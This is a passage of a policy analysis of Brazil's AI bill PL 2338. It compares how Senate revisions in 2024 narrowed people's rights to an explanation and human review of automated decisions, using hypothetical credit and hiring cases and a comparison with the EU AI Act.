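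Article 37 clearly covers claims for damages, because it applies to the "victim" and to the requirements of civil liability, but it may not cover a lawsuit that seeks only an explanation or a human review. In such a case the customer could rely on the Code of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge shift the burden of proof to the party better able to produce the evidence.

### Procons, Senacon and consumer associations

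Procons are state and municipal consumer protection bodies. They take complaints, try to negotiate a solution, inspect companies and impose penalties under the CDC, including fines and suspension of a service. Unlike courts, they cannot decide claims for damages. A Procon is probably the easiest place for a single refused customer to start, and several hundred similar complaints could reveal a pattern that one complaint would not.

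Senacon, the national consumer secretariat in the Ministry of Justice, coordinates the consumer protection system and can open cases of national importance. It would therefore be well placed to act if the bank used the same model across the country. It also runs consumidor.gov.br, a website where consumers negotiate directly with participating companies. Associations such as Idec can advise consumers, petition regulators and bring collective actions, but they cannot impose fines.

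All this applies only to consumer relations. The job applicant is not the employer's consumer, so she would have to go to the labour courts. Labour prosecutors could also bring a collective case over the screening software.

Penalties under the AI law could be added to those under the CDC and the LGPD. Under Article 50, the new penalties do not replace the existing ones, and Gomes rejected an amendment on accumulating penalties for the same conduct. The bank could therefore face a Procon fine for abusive treatment of consumers, an ANPD fine for misusing personal data and a Central Bank fine under the AI law. Regulators would have to consider any final penalty already imposed for the same act, which should reduce the total but would not rule out a second fine.

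### What already works without the bill

The customers can already use Article 20 of the LGPD, which lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing of personal data. It expressly includes decisions about their credit profile. On request, the company must also give clear information about the criteria and procedures it used, subject to trade secrets. If it refuses on grounds of secrecy, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination. These provisions apply whether or not a system is classified as high-risk, so the LGPD could offer more protection in credit decisions than PL 2338 would if regulators left credit scoring off the high-risk list.

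The main weakness of Article 20 is the word "solely". If an employee formally approves each refusal, the bank can argue that the article does not apply. The review also does not have to involve a person. Congress passed a rule in 2019 that would have required human review, subject to regulation, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. His government argued that the rule would make many companies' business models unworkable, particularly those of startups, interfere with credit risk analysis, and reduce the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand, so the bank may answer a request by running the data through another automated check.

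A customer whose request fails can petition the ANPD after complaining to the bank, or go to a consumer body or a court. Credit law adds further rights. People listed in a positive credit register, which records how reliably they pay their debts, can learn the main elements and criteria of their risk analysis. The Superior Court of Justice has ruled that lenders may use credit scores without consent, but that consumers may ask which personal data went into a score and where the data came from. The customer could use these rights to learn that the bank used postcodes, but probably not how many points each one took off the score.

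Two other bills before the Chamber would go further. One is a consumer-AI bill that the Science, Technology and Innovation Committee approved on 23 June 2026, a substitute by Deputy David Soares that combines three proposals. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), consumers could ask for the criteria behind automated decisions, including credit decisions, and could appeal and request human review. The bill would also ban algorithmic discrimination and let people have their personal data deleted from the databases used to train or run AI systems. Data in the credit system are exempt from deletion, so the bank's customers could contest a refusal but could not use this right to remove their payment history from the model's data.

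The other bill, introduced in the Senate in 2019, covers only credit scores. It would entitle people in the positive credit register to know the method used to calculate their score, including the mathematical or statistical model (Senado Federal, 2019). The Senate sent it to the Chamber on 27 October 2025. If it became law, the customers would have a much stronger basis for asking how many points they had lost because of their postcode.

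## Did the Senate narrow the rights?

The Senate narrowed the rights in two stages. By June 2024, the bill had lost the fixed deadline for explanations and several detailed rights that were in Senator Pacheco's 2023 version. By December, it let people demand an explanation or a human review only if the system was high-risk, however badly the result had affected them. A few changes widened the rights, and several attempts to cut them further failed.

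### Three versions compared

The table compares the bill Pacheco introduced in May 2023 with Gomes's substitute of 18 June 2024 and his draft of 3 December 2024. "Relevant legal effects" roughly means negative legal consequences for a person's fundamental rights.

| | 2023 bill | June 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to an explanation | Any AI system | High-risk systems and those with relevant legal effects | High-risk systems only |
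| Rights to contest a result and to human review | Results with relevant legal effects or a significant impact on the person's interests | High-risk systems and those with relevant legal effects | High-risk systems only |
| Contents of an explanation | Criteria, procedures and main factors, including five listed items | Five listed items | "Sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information, with details left to regulation |
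| Deadline for an explanation | 15 days, extendable once by another 15 | "Reasonable" time | "Reasonable" time |
| Information about the use of AI | Before use, with a list of contents | In advance, with no such list | No stated time |
| Human participation in decisions | Any AI system | Any AI system | No longer a separate right |
| If human involvement is impossible | Re-examine the contested decision and repair any damage | Re-examine the contested decision | "Effective alternative measures" |
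| Preliminary risk assessment | Duty | Duty | Good practice for most agents |
| Credit scoring | High-risk | A ground for adding a system to the high-risk list | Not mentioned |
| Large-scale content recommendation | Not listed | High-risk | Not listed |

Most of the later cuts date from the version of 28 November 2024. Gomes's accompanying list of main changes includes four that affect these rights. They removed the relevant-legal-effects trigger, took human participation out of the basic rights, added a clause on the state of the art, and made risk assessments optional. All four therefore seem to have come after his July version.

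Gomes's list does not mention the five contents of an explanation or the duty to re-examine decisions. Both were gone from the bill by 28 November, but he may have removed them in July. In December he linked changes in Article 6 to amendments by senators including Marcos Pontes, Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira, but did not specify what each had changed. Content recommendation stayed on the bill's high-risk list until 3 December.

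### What had gone by June 2024

The 15-day deadline was probably the biggest practical loss. Under the 2023 bill, the rejected accounting applicant would have received her explanation within 30 days at most, perhaps while the vacancy was still open.

The 2023 bill would also have required the company to tell her more before she applied. The company would have had to describe the software, identify who operated it, explain what part humans played in the decision, and disclose the categories of personal data involved and the measures it took on accuracy and discrimination. The June text still required "prior" information but dropped this list, and the December text also dropped the word "prior".

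Another lost provision listed grounds for contesting a result. People could object to inferences that relied on unsuitable data or statistically unreliable methods, or that failed to properly consider their individual characteristics. This last ground would have fit the case of the bank customers refused loans because of their postcodes. They could still make the same objection under Article 6 if regulators classified the model as high-risk, but the bank could more easily dismiss it.

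The 2023 bill required meaningful human involvement and a final decision by a person when results were hard to reverse or could endanger someone's life or physical safety. The June text only required that human supervisors be able to prioritize managing irreversible risks.

The test for indirect discrimination changed twice. In 2023, a neutral rule that disadvantaged a group counted as discrimination unless it had a reasonable and legitimate justification. In June, it counted unless it was not abusive or unlawful. In December, it counted only if it was abusive or unlawful. The December change in wording was small, but it could affect who has to prove what. A company would normally have to prove that an exception applies, whereas the applicant would normally have to prove each part of the definition. Under the December version, she might therefore depend on a judge to reverse the burden of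 proof.

In *Parecer*, Gomes (2024) explained that he had kept the bill's list of rights but removed "very prescriptive" provisions that could make the law rigid. He also noted that many AI systems are trivial, such as spelling correctors, spam filters and the opponents in card games. This is a fair criticism of the 2023 right to an explanation, which covered any AI recommendation, so a music service might have had to explain within 15 days why it suggested a song. But while it justifies limiting the right to serious cases, it doesn't justify removing the deadline from those cases.

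### What went between June and December

Removing the relevant-legal-effects trigger matters most to people affected by systems outside the high-risk list. Under the June text, the bank's customers could have argued that refusing them credit because of their postcode restricted their right to equal treatment. If a judge agreed, they could have demanded an explanation and a review without waiting for a regulator to classify the model. Under the December text, they must show that credit scoring is high-risk.

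Gomes justified the change as a way to tie duties to risk and increase legal certainty. A company can check a list before it launches a product, but it may not know in advance whether a particular result will affect someone's fundamental rights. However, the list uses undefined terms, such as "essential" services, which limit the gain in certainty.

The right to human participation applied to every system, though it was weaker than it sounds because it depended on the context, the level of risk and the state of the art. A customer stuck in a loop with a phone company's chatbot could have used it to ask for a person. Gomes argued that the idea should apply only to high-risk systems, where the rights to explanation, contestation and review make it more precise. Gomes is right about those systems, but the bill leaves the phone customer with no equivalent right.

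The five contents of an explanation in the June text were:

- how the system works and the expected consequences of the decision for the person;
- how far the system contributed to the decision;
- the data and their source, the criteria and, where appropriate, the weight of each criterion in the person's case;
- how to contest the decision;
- the level of human supervision and how to request human review.

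The third item would have given the applicant a direct argument for being told about the 15 points she lost for her employment gap. The second would have helped her find out whether the recruiter had made a real decision or only glanced at her score. A regulation could restore the whole list, but until then each company would decide what counted as "sufficient". If its answer was vague, she would have to challenge it.

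The need to protect trade secrets does not fully explain this cut. The June text already required explanations to protect them, so a company could have withheld a secret formula and still answered the other items.

An earlier version of the bill required alternative measures from the agent when human supervision was impossible or took disproportionate effort. Those measures had to ensure that the contested decision was re-examined, taking the person's arguments into account. Someone whose payment was blocked in milliseconds by an anti-fraud system could have insisted on this. Now the measures need only be "effective", and a bank might argue that better automatic checks are enough.

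However, the December text strengthened the right to human review in one respect. In June, Article 6 offered "supervision or human review", so a company could have argued that it only had to supervise the system, not review individual cases. The December text offers only human review. The 2023 bill had also excused companies from human review where it was demonstrably impossible, while the December exemption mentions only supervision.

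The December text is less clear than the June text about what reviewers and supervisors can do. The June text required supervisors to be able to ignore, override or reverse a high-risk system's result, and to be aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The December text mentions only the ability to understand, interpret, decide and intervene. In November, Gomes rejected Amendment 130, which would have removed court systems from the high-risk list if humans supervised them. His reason was that operators may trust AI results without questioning them properly, which also supports keeping the June text's more detailed duties.

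### Cuts outside the rights chapter

Other changes make the remaining rights harder to use. Under the June text, developers and deployers had to assess a system's risk before releasing or using it, and keep records of all assessments for five years. A customer disputing the bank's claim that its model was low-risk could have asked a regulator or judge to obtain the record. Under the December text, there may be no record unless a sectoral authority asks for one.

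Gomes made the assessment optional in response to part of Amendment 146, by Senator Mara Gabrilli. In the same document, he rejected an amendment that would have deleted the assessment provisions, saying they were important for classifying risk. If the assessment is that important, letting companies decide whether to do it seems hard to justify. In December, he defended the looser rules as a way to respect and encourage economic freedom.

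In November, Gomes also removed the *encarregado*, a person or committee that companies with high-risk systems would have had to appoint as a contact for affected people and regulators. He wanted to avoid imposing a rigid internal structure on companies. A small employer may not need a separate officer, but the applicant would have had a known place to send her request. The Article 9 duty to explain how people can exercise their rights also shrank. In June it covered every AI system, but it no longer covers people who have only the basic rights.

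Three changes to the high-risk rules are also important:

- Credit scoring moved from the list in 2023 to the criteria for adding new systems in June, and was in neither by 3 December. Gomes had written in June that such systems should "remain" high-risk because of their serious consequences, even though his own text had already taken them off the list.
- The employment entry no longer mentions the allocation of tasks. A delivery rider whose app gives the best-paid trips to others would have to argue that it is evaluating the rider's performance or behaviour.
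- Content recommendation left the list, so a trader whose posts a social network stopped showing to followers could no longer rely on it to demand an explanation or a review.

On the last of these, Gomes argued that the entry was too generic and that the bill must never be used to restrict freedom of expression. Vague wording is a reasonable concern, but the June entry was fairly specific. It covered large-scale, significantly automated distribution of content by services that aim to maximise the time people spend on them. He also rejected Amendment 189, which would have kept a version of the entry for services that children use, arguing that the bill already bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. That ban would not help a parent who wants to know why an app keeps showing a teenager videos about extreme dieting.

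Regulators could in principle put recommendation systems back on the list, because harm to children and risks to freedom of expression remain among the criteria for adding new uses. But the later rule that reserves some regulation of online content for separate legislation could stop them.

### What survived, and what senators refused

Amendment 37, by Senator Izalci Lucas, would have limited the whole law to high-risk AI, so people affected by most AI systems could have lost the basic rights. Gomes rejected it in June.

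The Senate also kept access to the courts. Amendment 42, by Senator Efraim Filho, would have left people with only the administrative route, to keep minor compliance disputes from overloading the courts. Gomes accepted it in part. He agreed that people should preferably use the administrative route, but noted that Article 5 of the Constitution does not allow a law to exclude the courts. But Article 11 of the bill does not include that preference.

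Gomes also rejected Amendment 169, by Senator Mecias de Jesus, which would have put further limits on the Article 6 rights, including good faith, reasonableness and technical feasibility. But when Gomes added the state-of-the-art clause in November, he had explained that the rights should extend to what is "technically feasible". A company could cite that explanation to argue that technical feasibility still limits the rights.

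Amendment 180, by Senator Humberto Costa, and Amendment 188, by Senator Rogério Carvalho, would have changed the bill's guidelines on work to guarantee human review of automated dismissals and disciplinary punishments. Both failed. Gomes replied that the guidelines already gave minimum guarantees and that the executive should develop the policy. A worker dismissed by software could still use Article 6, since the high-risk list includes decisions to end employment. It is less certain that a worker could use it against a punishment, because the list does not name warnings or suspensions without pay. The worker would have to argue that the punishment was part of evaluating performance or behaviour.

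One change gives people a better chance of using their rights. Under the June text, the competent authority "could" issue guidelines on how to exercise them against each AI agent. Since November, Article 10 has required it to do so, though without a deadline.

### The case for and against narrowing

Gomes argued mainly for proportionality, with heavier duties only where the risk was greater. In November he said the bill relied more on action after problems arise and much less on rules before a product's release. He contrasted this with Europe's "precautionary" approach, citing criticism in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness. In June he had also recorded a warning from Brazil's federal audit court that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation.

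Several amendments concerned cost. In response to one, Gomes agreed to drop large-scale use as a criterion for high risk because most AI systems use large amounts of data and the burden could be heavy. In his June report, he thanks many contributors, including the banking federation Febraban, the technology association Brasscom, Idec and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, but he does not say which group asked for which change.

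However, a system that relies on action after the fact needs people who can discover and report problems. The narrowing is hardest to defend here, because the December text reduces checks before release and also makes it harder for some people to get an explanation afterwards. If a bank doesn't have to assess its model and customers can't find out why it refused them, a regulator may not hear about the postcode rule at all.

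The critics' proposals would reverse many of these cuts. Coalizão Direitos na Rede would extend the Article 6 rights to anyone who can show danger or actual harm. This would partly replace the lost trigger of "relevant legal effects", although that might have been easier to prove for a refused loan. Its proposed right to know a system's capabilities and limitations would restore some of the information in the 2023 bill, and deleting the state-of-the-art clause would undo a November addition. CGI.br's proposal to make assessments compulsory would restore the June position, and Idec's request on credit scoring would return to the 2023 list. Data Privacy Brasil's proposed right to object to AI training would go beyond all three versions.

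A short list of what an explanation must contain would add little work for a company that already has to write one. Extending human review to every system that harms someone would add much more, especially for services with millions of users. The Chamber could therefore restore some of the detail about explanations without restoring the broader right to human review.

### How does this compare with the EU?

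Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk AI system. It covers decisions based on the output of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

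The EU requires both a high-risk system and a serious effect, while Brazil's June text required only one of the two. The December text requires only a high-risk system and also covers recommendations and predictions, so it is broader than Article 86 in those respects. But the EU lists assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when detecting fraud, so the bank's customers would have a clearer claim under EU law.

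The AI Act does not give people a general right to human review. They must rely instead on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A similar reading in Brazil would help the applicant whose recruiter rejected her after glancing at her score.

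### Has the Chamber proposed changes?

No Chamber draft rewriting the rights chapter appears to have been published. By mid-July 2026 the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The rapporteur can draw on the proposals attached to the bill, but attaching them does not change Chapter II.

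The consumer-AI bill that a Chamber committee approved in June 2026 comes closest to offering a competing set of rights. TeleSíntese reported that it also provides for audits to combat algorithmic discrimination. But the bill covers only consumers, so the job applicant's rights would still depend on what the Chamber does with PL 2338.
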